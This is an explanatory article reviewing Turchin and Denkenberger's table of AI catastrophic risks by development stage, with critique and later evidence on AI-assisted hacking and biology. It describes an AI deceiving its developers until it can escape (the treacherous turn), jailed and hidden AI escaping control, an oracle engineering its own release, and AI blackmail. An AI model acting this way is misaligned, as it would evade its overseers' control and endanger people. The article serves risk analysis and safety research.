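# Classifying AI catastrophic risks by the development stage of the AI system

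## The scheme, its origin and the concepts it needs

Catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are ways AI might cause human extinction or the end of civilization. Researchers have sorted these risks by who intends the harm, by what causes it and by whether the problem starts before or after an AI goes into use. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger sorted them by how developed the AI is. They claim that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of development, so no single safety measure covers them all. A program that is good at one thing and cannot improve itself is dangerous mainly as a tool or through an accident. For example, somebody might use it to design a pathogen, or a computer virus with some AI in it might spread through the machines that run power stations.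 A system that has begun to improve itself, but that its makers could still switch off, is dangerous because it has a reason to stop them. Once a system has taken over the world, it has no opponents left, and the danger comes from its goals or from it breaking down when people depend on it.

There is probably no one simple solution to AI catastrophes, because each safety measure acts on something in particular. Alignment, the effort to make an AI's goals agree with human values, acts on the system's goals, so it does not help against a virus that does exactly what a hostile government built it to do. Turchin and Denkenberger make a similar point about simple systems in general. They say methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not carry over to such systems, which depend mainly on people. They also describe several dozen catastrophic scenarios and treat the length of the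 list as a sign that there is no one simple solution. This is weaker support, since a single remedy can work against many scenarios, as a sprinkler deals with most of the ways a house can catch fire.

A ban on AI looks more like the sprinkler. Their answer is that humanity would still face other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, and would have no powerful AI to help. This gives a reason to think a ban would have drawbacks, but it doesn't show that a ban would fail to address the AI catastrophes.

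### The terms

*Narrow AI*, as Turchin and Denkenberger use the term, does not improve itself and is strong only in particular domains. A chess program, for example, can beat any grandmaster but cannot do unrelated tasks. A narrow system might still be better than any human at finding security holes in software or writing fraudulent emails, which would be enough to make it a weapon.

*Human-level AI* does most mental tasks about as well as people do. A single system could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software. The term is loose because people's abilities differ, and a machine may be far better than people at arithmetic but worse at noticing that a customer is lying. Turchin and Denkenberger use it for the approximate level at which self-improvement probably starts. They also consider a world in which human-level AI exists but technical difficulties or a permanent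 ban hold back superhuman AI, and they discuss the risks of that case together with those of narrow AI. So self-improvement matters more to their scheme than generality does.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version makes further improvements. For example, an AI that writes AI software might rewrite itself, become better at writing such software, and use that greater skill in its next rewrite. A chess program that its programmers replace with a stronger version is not an example, because the new version is no better at programming than the old one. Recursive self-improvement might end in a *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field (quoted in Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic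 Discipline*).

*Takeoff* is the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In a *hard takeoff* this takes days to months. For example, a laboratory might have a capable assistant in March and, by May, a system that its staff can neither understand nor stop. In a *soft takeoff* it takes years, while several companies improve their systems release by release and rivals and regulators can examine each one. Turchin and Denkenberger say in one place that a hard takeoff lasts days or weeks, and in another that it lasts weeks or months. They point out that discussions of hard and soft takeoff usually conflate how long the process takes with how many projects go through it at once, and they think the number of projects may matter more. If ten systems went through takeoff in the same two weeks, the takeoff would be very hard, but quite possibly none of them would win.

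A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top and no effective rival. The term is Bostrom's, and Turchin (2014) used it in a chart of ways to prevent human extinction. The relevant singleton here is an AI that controls the Earth and can stop anyone from building a second one. A world government that held all the world's weapons would also be a singleton, even without AI.

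A *treacherous turn* is the moment when an AI that had been cooperating begins to act against its creators. For example, an AI might pass every safety test for two years, while its developers could still delete it, then stop obeying in the week it manages to copy itself beyond their reach. The developers would have learned from the tests only how the AI behaved while they could delete it.

### The baseline story

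Turchin and Denkenberger fit these terms into a story from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the story, AI grows more capable until one system crosses a threshold and can improve itself. Its progress then depends on its own growing skill. It soon outperforms every other system by many orders of magnitude and, because nothing can check it, becomes a singleton.

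The reason for expecting a threshold goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who, as Burden and colleagues recount, imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how much time would pass between improvements, and if each is much harder to find than the last, the process might slow to a halt. Burden and colleagues describe the twentieth-century versions of these ideas as purely speculative. They credit Yudkowsky and Bostrom with more rigor, but note that this later work assumed an AI that acts to maximize expected utility, and that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously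 do so.

Turchin and Denkenberger point out that self-improvement leads to a single ruler, or singleton, only if it is very quick and there is a rather long lag between the first team to build such an AI and the next. If either condition is missing, they argue, many AIs will rise together, and these may share the world or go to war over it. They also mention other routes to a singleton, such as an AI that works with a large nation-state.

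Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research center at Oxford, that the most direct path to an intelligence explosion is the automation of AI research and development, and that AI agents which transform themselves have no natural role in it. On this view, a whole research operation improves, including many programs and perhaps many people, and there may be no particular system that crosses the threshold. If so, a scheme that puts its first major boundary at self-improvement would be hard to apply.

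Turchin and Denkenberger present the story only as a baseline to compare other scenarios with, so they need not claim that it is true in every detail. They still derive their stages from it, and they add one that they call *young AI*. A young AI is somewhat above human level and already improves itself, but it is neither superintelligent nor all-powerful, so it must fight for its own survival.

### From the map to the paper

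In *A Map: Typology of Human Extinction Risks*, Turchin describes collecting around a hundred ways in which humanity might die out, though he says not all of them are really dangerous. He sorted them by mechanism and by the historical epoch in which each could happen. He wanted something like a periodic table, whose arrangement would help him predict risks that nobody had listed yet. Replacing the historical epoch with the level of an AI gives the beginnings of the later scheme.

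Turchin applied the method to AI in a chart that he showed in June 2015 at a Moscow meetup of readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. In July he posted it on the forum as *A Map: AGI Failures Modes and Levels* (2015); AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published the text. The map already has the main levels: failure before self-improvement, failure during takeoff, failure after the AI has taken over the world, and late halting of the AI. Turchin called the map a draft and wrote that most of the ideas came from Yudkowsky's chapter, chapter 8 of Bostrom's book, the blog of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the Russian-language blog hitthelimit.

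In the post, Turchin also asks whether an AI's self-improvement or its bad goals come first. He takes from Goertzel the idea that the bad goals should come first, which would give people a short period to protect themselves before the AI was clever enough to hide those goals. Turchin is less hopeful, because many goals are harmless on a small scale. A thousand paperclips are good, a trillion are useless, and 10³⁰ threaten everybody's existence. Someone who inspected the AI when it had made only a thousand would find nothing to object to.

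Within months, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cited the map in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). He described it as work on the undesirable behaviors that AGIs can show at different stages of their development, and claimed that his own paper, which sorts the risks differently, was the first systematic classification of pathways to malevolent AI. The sentence also appears in the workshop version, Yampolskiy (2016), *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence*.

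Turchin then turned the map into an article with Denkenberger, who worked at Tennessee State University and at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters. They put several versions of the preprint on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers. The journal *AI & Society* published the article online on 3 May 2018 and then in volume 35, issue 1 (2020), pages 147–163, so citations dated 2018 and 2020 refer to the same paper. Others have since built on such lists. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) names Turchin's work among the taxonomies one could start from, going through each pathway to danger and looking for methods to close it.

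Turchin's emphasis on the earliest stage changed between 2015 and the paper. In 2015 he wrote that an extinction-level failure before self-improvement was unlikely, though several were conceivable. In the paper, he and Denkenberger find it "especially worrying" that researchers neglect narrow-AI viruses and the risks of young AI, because both are nearer in time. This doesn't imply a new probability estimate, since the paper leaves the relative probability of the scenarios to future work.

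Companion papers each cover one part of the scheme. *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, a 2018 book chapter by Turchin and Denkenberger, argues that a self-improving AI would tend to arm itself. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity* (2018) assesses swarms of killer drones. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (2019), which Turchin and Denkenberger wrote with Green for the collection *Artificial Superintelligence*, compares measures that make one AI safe with measures that would keep every AI on Earth from being dangerous.

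### The gap and the scope

Turchin and Denkenberger thought that public debate had focused on two extremes. One was mild harms, chiefly job losses, and the other was the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal. Told to make as many paperclips as possible, it turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory, and it stops its overseers from interfering because interference would mean fewer paperclips. Neither extreme covers a self-improving AI escaping its makers or a drone army that receives a wrong command. Turchin and Denkenberger also complain of "orphaned" risks, which were once described but then dropped out of discussion because of fashion or quarrels between groups of researchers.

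Their remedy was to try to list every plausible hypothesis, because they reason that hypotheses can't be weighed against one another until the full range is known. They know the list is incomplete. They expect that some of the most serious risks are missing, and they left out some items on purpose to avoid giving terrorists ideas. They also don't weigh the hypotheses, so the number of scenarios listed under a stage doesn't show how likely things are to go wrong at that stage.

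The scheme covers only global catastrophes, defined as events that end in human extinction or the end of civilization, so a cyberattack that killed a million people would not count. It does not cover existential risks in the wider sense, which include drastic damage to humanity's future potential even if people survive. It also excludes *s-risks*, or risks of astronomical suffering, such as endless torture by an evil AI. Other exclusions are suffering inside computer simulations, the distortion of human values, the death of alien civilizations, accidents with self-driving cars and technological unemployment.

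They do not always keep to this definition. They discuss an AI built to torture people, which they themselves class as an s-risk. They also discuss a singleton that ignores humanity but confines it to Earth. They concede that this may at first look like only a loss of potential, but argue that it fits the definition because people without advanced AI or spacecraft could not protect themselves from engineered pathogens or an asteroid. Unemployment also reappears among their examples for narrow AI, on the grounds that people whose labor has lost its value might, over a century or so, die out like a species that loses its habitat to a competitor. Whether unemployment belongs on a list of catastrophes depends on how confident one is about what would happen in the century after the jobs disappear, and they support that part of the argument mostly with the analogy.

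## How the table is built: stages of AI against the agent responsible

Turchin and Denkenberger put their whole classification into one table. Its eight rows are stages in the development of AI, from the programs of 2018 to an AI that has spread across the galaxy. Its ten columns show who or what is responsible for the catastrophe, such as a careless operator, a terrorist or the AI itself. Most cells are empty, but some contain an "iconic" example, such as swarms of killer drones in the cell for early AI and deliberate human malice.

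The paper gives a practical reason for each axis. More powerful AI will probably come later, so we can roughly estimate how long we have to prepare for a catastrophe from how powerful an AI must be to cause it. If we know who would cause it, we know whether to aim prevention at scientists, states, society as a whole or the AI. Drone swarms don't need much better AI than existed in 2018, so on this reasoning, preparation against them should start early and be aimed at the armies and terrorists who might launch them.

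### The rows

The first two rows cover narrow AI. *Narrow AI (now)* is the AI of 2018, which could play games and drive cars. *Robotic brains* are narrow systems with some command of language, which Turchin and Denkenberger expected soon in self-driving cars, military drones and home robots.

The next four rows cover young AI. The first two are *human-level AI* and the *treacherous turn*. The third is *jailed AI*, which has turned on its creators but hasn't yet escaped their control. It might, for example, be running on a sealed computer whose owners now know it is hostile. The fourth is *hidden AI*, which has escaped into the internet but is too weak to take over the Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger allow that an AI might skip some of these steps.

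The last two rows are for mature AI, which has already taken over: the *singleton AI*, and the *galactic AI* that it might become in the long run as it expands into space. Here is the table with one example for each row:

| Stage | Row | Example | Column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | Narrow AI (now) | Accident in critical infrastructure | Human error |
| Narrow AI | Robotic brains | Swarms of killer drones | Human terror |
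| Young AI | Human-level AI | Robots replace humans | Interaction of many agents |
| Young AI | Treacherous turn | AI kills humans to dominate the world | Non-aligned AI |
| Young AI | Jailed AI | AI causes a catastrophe in order to escape | Non-aligned AI |
| Young AI | Hidden AI | AI uses the atoms in human bodies as material | Non-aligned AI |
| Mature AI | Singleton AI | AI fills the universe with smiley faces | Wrongly aligned AI |
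| Mature AI | Galactic AI | Attack by an alien AI | Interaction of many agents |

### The columns

Turchin's text for *A Map* in 2015 orders failures by level and has no axis for the agent responsible. The idea for that axis came from work on who might destroy the world. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies in detail and almost ignored the people who might use them. If we only count technologies, a peaceable world with many that could wipe out its inhabitants looks more dangerous than a warlike world with one, but the warlike world is more likely to destroy itself. Torres divided catastrophes into *error* and *terror*, according to whether the agent intended them. Torres thought that far more agents could end the world by accident than would do so on purpose, since someone who wants everybody dead must also be willing to die.

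Turchin responded with *The map of agents which may create x-risks* (existential risks). He added superpowers, corporations and people who gamble with civilization for their own benefit. In the later table, the gamblers have a column next to human error and human terror. They include the scientist who runs a dangerous experiment for fame and the AI company owner who puts profit before safety. Turchin and Denkenberger call them "rational" in quotation marks because the gamblers overlook how many others are gambling in the same way. If a thousand companies each independently take a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the world, the chance that at least one of them ends it is about 63%.

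The next column covers the AI's own errors and bugs, as when an AI that runs the world stops working. Three more columns cover bad relations between an AI and people. A *non-aligned* AI, such as the paperclip maximizer, has goals that conflict with human values. A *wrongly aligned* AI has misunderstood those values. For example, an AI told to maximize happiness might count smiles and cover the universe with smiley faces. The third type faithfully serves malevolent humans. When an AI competently pursues a bad goal, Turchin and Denkenberger blame AI safety researchers, or the organization that built the AI without doing enough safety research.

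Another column covers the interaction of many agents. In an arms race, each side may act sensibly given what the other does, yet both may end up worse off than if neither had armed. Regulating one side won't help, so Turchin and Denkenberger recommend measures that affect all of society.

The final two columns involve no agency. In one, a *tool AI* or an *oracle AI*, which only answers questions, causes a disaster without having aims of its own. For example, an oracle might recommend a policy that looks good but turns out to be terrible. The other, *AI non-existence*, covers catastrophes that a powerful AI would have prevented, whether the AI is missing or exists but does nothing. By contrast, *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, lists "No AI" among the solutions, despite the drawbacks of a ban. Calling AI non-existence an agent-free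 cause is odd if the AI is missing because a government banned it, since prevention would then have to address the government.

The columns also mix three questions: whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether anybody intended it and how many agents took part. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats these as separate dimensions called entity, intent and polarity. Suppose an operator's wrong command starts a drone war between two states. The war results from both an error and the interaction of two agents. Chin can record both facts, but Turchin and Denkenberger have to choose one column for the war.

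They recognize that accidents usually have several causes, but argue that most have a main contributor, whose failure or malevolence is the direct cause, and that prevention should concentrate there. Their own example, the 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car, shows how hard it can be to find the main contributor. They first use it to illustrate human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road. Later they say that the car's ability to recognize pedestrians clearly needs improvement. Both failures contributed, and either remedy might have prevented the crash. If the same accident can go into two columns, we can't tell from the column alone where most of the effort should go.

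### One pandemic in several rows

The scheme is most useful when the same physical harm appears at several stages. An engineered pandemic is a good example because Turchin and Denkenberger return to it throughout the paper.

In the first row, a person uses narrow AI to help design dangerous pathogens. The person is responsible, so prevention means keeping dangerous people away from the necessary tools. Turchin and Denkenberger say that machines able to produce a virus automatically need protection against unauthorized access. In *The map of agents*, Turchin adds that if technology gives enough people such tools, only their number will matter, not their exact motives. With millions of home laboratories, it would matter little whether a particular owner was a terrorist or careless.

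The same person and the same pathogen can also belong in the row for robotic brains, under AI non-existence, because nobody has built an AI able to stop the spread of dangerous biotechnology. Turchin and Denkenberger's remedy is a global control system, which would most likely need some limited form of superintelligence. This conflicts with the first remedy. Someone worried about AI in the hands of terrorists might want to slow AI down, whereas someone worried about terrorists in a world without a protective AI might want to speed it up. The table shows that both worries concern the same event, but it can't show which should take priority, because that depends on how likely each is.

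In the row for hidden AI, a pandemic could happen without any human wanting one. An escaped AI might release a pathogen to stop other teams from building rivals. Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to choose simple and brutal methods because it is in a hurry and isn't yet superintelligent. Besides checking the motives of laboratory staff, people would also have to prevent the AI's escape or make sure beforehand that it had no reason to release a pathogen.

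If there are several powerful AIs, a hostile one might threaten to release a virus unless a friendly one gives in. The threat works only because the friendly AI cares about people, so giving that AI good values is not a complete defense. Something also has to prevent or restrain the hostile AI.

The last case is a singleton that ignores humanity but won't let people build another AI. If somebody then releases a pathogen, a human is responsible, as in the first row, but people can no longer lift the ban on building AI that left them exposed. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest trying to persuade an indifferent singleton that preserving humanity has some small value to it. It would be better to do this before the singleton takes over.

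Chin gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks a single profile: intentional, caused by humans and involving a single agent. That profile fits the terrorist in the first row but not the escaped AI or the blackmail. So sorting by stage shows causes that a profile built around misuse leaves out.

However, some remedies are the same at every stage. A vaccine works against a pathogen no matter who released it, and so do early detection and stockpiles of protective equipment. A clever AI might design a second pathogen to get around the vaccine, so the vaccine could be a weaker defense against an AI than against a terrorist, but it would still be worth having. The rows differ mainly in how to stop a person or an AI from releasing the pathogen.

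### Counting the cells

Eight rows and ten columns make 80 cells. In the preprint, 26 of them have an entry:

| Cause | Narrow AI (2 rows) | Young AI (4 rows) | Mature AI (2 rows) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human error, terror or "rational" risk | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| AI's errors, or an AI that is non-aligned, wrongly aligned or serving malevolent humans | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Interaction of many agents | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
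| No agency | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 8 | 26 |

All six human causes are in the two narrow-AI rows, and nine of the ten entries in the AI columns are in later rows. If the human causes were spread over the stages in the same proportions as all 26 entries, only about three would be in the narrow-AI rows. So the axes are not independent, and we can make a good guess at an entry's column from its stage.

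This matters because Turchin and Denkenberger claim to show that different types of catastrophe "dominate" at each level of AI. The pattern in the table could arise even if that claim were false, although it looks like supporting evidence.

One way to link an AI's stage to the agent responsible is by definition. Torres treats narrow AI as a tool that agents can use, and an AI with at least human-level intelligence as an agent itself. Under this rule, humans cause the early catastrophes because narrow AI doesn't count as an agent. Turchin and Denkenberger come close to adopting the rule. They say that problems in programming an AI's agency may count as human error, but that a full-blown agent may count as autonomous. Suppose a programmer carelessly gives an AI the goal of maximizing smiles. This counts as human error while the AI is weak, but as a wrongly aligned AI when it takes over the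 world, although the programmer's mistake is the same. The link is not completely automatic, because Turchin and Denkenberger also attribute limited agency to a self-driving car, which has a goal, subgoals and a model of the road.

The pattern also depends on which examples they chose. Several of the empty cells could have entries that come straight from their own text:

- People might use nuclear strikes to stop an AI that has escaped. That would be a human-caused catastrophe in the row for hidden AI.
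- The owners of the escaped AI might send a copy of it to hunt it down, and the two might go to war. That belongs under many agents, in the same row.
- An oracle AI might give advice through a narrow text channel that leads, by a roundabout route, to its own release. That could go under oracle AI, in the row for jailed AI.
- The first programmers might accidentally leave a bug that does nothing until the AI rules the world. That is a human error in the row for singleton AI.

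These four additions would bring the table to 30 entries and place two of the eight human causes after the narrow stage, so the tendency would still be strong but would now have exceptions. The eight-cell matrix in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* has examples for every combination of timing and cause, which suggests that one can fill most cells of such a table with a little effort.

We think the pattern still has some truth in it. Direct human misuse should become less important once an AI has taken over, because people can't misuse an AI that controls them or give a wrong command to a robot army that no longer takes commands. This reasoning is much weaker for young AI. Its makers may still be able to switch it off, but they can forget to do so, or decide not to because a competitor is close behind. The twelve empty cells for human causes and young AI are therefore the least believable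 part of the table. Even a full table wouldn't show that one type of catastrophe dominates another, since it has at most one example in each cell and no probabilities.

### Rows that are not levels

The stages listed in the rows are different kinds of things. Narrow AI and human-level AI are levels of capability, while the treacherous turn is an event. Jailed, hidden and singleton AI describe positions a system could have in relation to people, and galactic AI describes how far it has spread.

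An AI can move up the capability levels without passing through the positions in order. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that an AI that works with its owners has an advantage, because it needn't spend resources on hiding and fighting. It might cooperate until it was a full-grown superintelligence and only then turn on them. Such an AI would reach the treacherous turn, which is a young-AI row, with the abilities of a mature AI, and it might never be jailed or hidden. They also discuss the possibility that a nuclear superpower might use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world. The superpower would then hold the position of a singleton without any self-improving AI.

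Work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, makes a similar separation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. The user's role can range from operator, who directs the work, to observer, who only watches. The same model could write code that a programmer approves line by line, or run overnight with nobody checking. This choice partly determines how much damage the model can do before somebody notices, but a table row for "human-level AI" doesn't record it.

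The choice of stages also affects where a given harm appears. Turchin and Denkenberger put AI-driven unemployment in the first row. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Morris and colleagues (2023) that attaches example risks to levels of autonomy, with over-reliance on AI at Level 1 and mass labor displacement at Level 4. Both placements of unemployment are reasonable, since a narrow program can take over one person's job, but replacing most workers probably requires systems that need little supervision.

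The table's placement of human-level AI also conflicts with the text. The table puts it under young AI, which by definition improves itself. In the text, young AI instead begins with a *seed AI*, a system in the earliest stages of self-improvement that probably still has its creators' help, and human-level AI that doesn't improve itself appears among the risks of narrow AI. The row's two entries, robots replacing humans and simulations without consciousness replacing humans, are both discussed mainly in the narrow-AI part of the paper. Moving them there leaves young AI with four entries, all in columns about bad relations between an AI and people. This correction alone makes the stage look even more uniform than before.

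Other entries are also hard to square with their rows:

- "Self-improving" ransomware, a program that extorts money, is in a row for AI that doesn't improve itself. This one is defensible, because the program pays people to improve it.
- A cold war between two AIs is in the singleton row, although a singleton has no effective rival.
- A hidden AI uses human atoms as material, although the text says that such an AI has only relatively simple means and discusses killing people for resources under singletons.
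- A doomsday weapon for blackmail is in the row for the treacherous turn and the column for AI that serves malevolent humans. In the text, the AI blackmails humanity to gain power for itself, and even a benevolent AI might do it.

These misplacements make the table a less reliable guide to when a danger will arrive and whom to watch, which is why it has two axes. The scenarios themselves are no less dangerous. An obvious fix is to record capability and position separately, so that a system could be human-level and hidden, or superintelligent and still cooperating with its owners. The argument about time to prepare would then apply only to capability, because an AI's abilities may grow fairly steadily over several years, but it can go from jailed to hidden within hours.

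## Narrow AI: catastrophes before any self-improvement

An AI could contribute to the collapse of civilization without having general intelligence. In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, Turchin calls an AI dangerous if it is powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe. Such an AI needn't be able to improve itself, and it might be unable to pass for a person in conversation. However, Turchin thinks most of the dangerous scenarios become serious only when AI has mostly human capabilities. If so, most of the risk at this stage comes from its most capable systems, which are already good at many things.

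Turchin and Denkenberger describe several routes to catastrophe at this stage. Hacked or faulty machines might do the damage, or AI might help somebody make biological weapons. Nuclear command systems might make a fatal error. A state might use narrow AI to take over the world, or an automated economy might slowly exclude people. Evidence has grown since 2018 that AI helps hackers and, less clearly, beginners in biology. The nuclear and takeover scenarios are still conjecture. The argument about the economy has improved a lot since 2018, but little direct evidence supports its conclusion.

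### Harm through machines

The physical harm a computer virus can do depends on how many machines it infects and how much damage each can do. A few machines are enough if they control nuclear weapons, but it might take billions of household robots to do comparable harm. In 2018 few computer systems could directly hurt anybody, but Turchin and Denkenberger expected the number to grow as cars, robots, factories and household devices went online.

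Narrow AI could help a virus infect more machines, even if the AI were good at nothing else. An ordinary virus often works on only one type of hardware and may need people to open an attachment. A virus with some AI in it might adapt itself to many types of hardware. It might also read somebody's email and write a convincing message that seems to come from a colleague, about the latest draft of an article.

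Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that a virus affecting only one kind of target would cause extinction. If every car stopped, for example, trains could still carry food. The danger is that many of the systems people depend on might fail together. If ten essential systems each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of all ten failing in the same year would be one in ten billion. But if one virus could get into all ten, the chance of a joint failure would be roughly the chance that somebody releases that virus.

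So this route needs a common cause, such as one highly adaptable virus or many viruses that appear at about the same time. A more advanced version of Stuxnet, the military virus that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, could also spread from the enemy's infrastructure to everybody else's. If such viruses improve gradually, antivirus companies can prepare for them, and people can turn off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a coordinated surprise attack would leave no time for either. The ransomware epidemics of 2017, WannaCry and Petya, spread around the world but did not come close to ending civilization.

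Ransomware that pays people to improve it would be a nuisance, but it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because extortion is profitable only while the victims are alive and have money. Drones are a more serious worry, although Turchin and Denkenberger think they are more likely to destabilize the world than to cause a catastrophe by themselves. A state can use drones anonymously, so it might stage an attack that two of its rivals blame on each other. The greatest danger would then be the war that followed.

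The clearest evidence that AI can run attacks on many targets is a November 2025 report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a small number of them. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders can't verify much of this account.

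If the report is right, AI reduces the number of skilled people an attack needs, so one group can attack more targets at once. That supports part of the case for this route. But the spies wanted information and had no reason to break anything. No known AI-driven attack has yet made essential systems fail in many countries at the same time.

### Help with biological weapons

AI might help with biological weapons by designing a new pathogen or by helping an inexperienced person make a known one. Assessing these two risks requires different evidence, because an expert could use a new design that a beginner couldn't.

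The best evidence on design comes from a system that really is narrow. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute trained AI models on DNA and had them propose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and can't infect people. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*, the researchers made and tested 285 designs, and 16 worked. One of the 16 included a protein from a more distantly related virus, a change human engineers had tried before without success. So a program with no general intelligence can sometimes do better than experts at designing a virus. But these viruses are very simple, most designs failed, and experts did the laboratory work.

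For novices, the results depend on whether they work at a computer or in a laboratory. Studies of novices mostly use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organization that tests AI systems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. The LLMs often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

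*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught them the tasks, and the LLMs ran without the software that normally screens for dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks.

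Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The LLM group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even that fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs lower the chance of success, to 2.62.

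The trial was too small to rule out a useful amount of help, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organization that ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence" that there was no large effect. This seems fair for mid-2025 models.

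The trial was also easier than real life in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps as separate tasks. But they could study only during the sessions and couldn't ask an expert for help, which made it harder. So the 5.2% isn't an estimate of how many beginners could make a weapon.

A common explanation for the result is that laboratory work requires *tacit knowledge*, which people gain by practice and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy after seeing somebody do it. But *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, and that the simplest forms of misuse don't need the expert judgment that takes years to develop. The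 trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which was more than the researchers expected, but hardly anybody in either group finished the whole sequence in eight weeks.

Bad advice may explain some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines a task that began with choosing the right materials, a step done on a computer rather than by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right materials. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 then used the right materials and method, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore about 41%, not the 21% implied by the earlier count. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

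If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right ones and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This is probably an overestimate, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. The task was also only one of the three in the core sequence. Still, the estimate is a good reason not to assume that the mid-2025 result holds for later models. Nobody has yet published a similar trial with those models.

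Automation could also reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and coordinate the equipment. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and deal with some equipment failures. The demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals and don't show that a beginner could use such a laboratory to do something dangerous.

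When beginners get more help from AI, the risk of a pandemic rises by a smaller proportion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from LLMs, an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely. One reason might be that beginners account for only part of that risk, since trained scientists can also cause outbreaks, by accident or on purpose. Most outbreaks would also be far less severe than a global catastrophe, which is why Turchin and Denkenberger concentrate on a *multipandemic*, in which many dangerous pathogens spread at once. The later evidence makes it more believable that AI can help with biology, but it provides little information about how likely a multipandemic is.

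### Whether alignment helps

Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that methods for controlling a superintelligence would work on narrow AI, because narrow AI depends mainly on people. They are right about weapons that do what their makers want, such as a hostile government's virus. They are also mostly right about a model that takes in DNA sequences and outputs new ones, because a sequence doesn't show whether the user is a doctor or a terrorist.

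But the claim is much less convincing for general-purpose LLMs, because developers train them to refuse dangerous requests. Whether a terrorist gets help therefore depends on the system's training as well as on the user. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven leading LLMs. The closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, frequently refused questions about risky biology or had them blocked by a separate filter. Only the refusals are evidence that alignment helps, because a filter doesn't change the model's goals.

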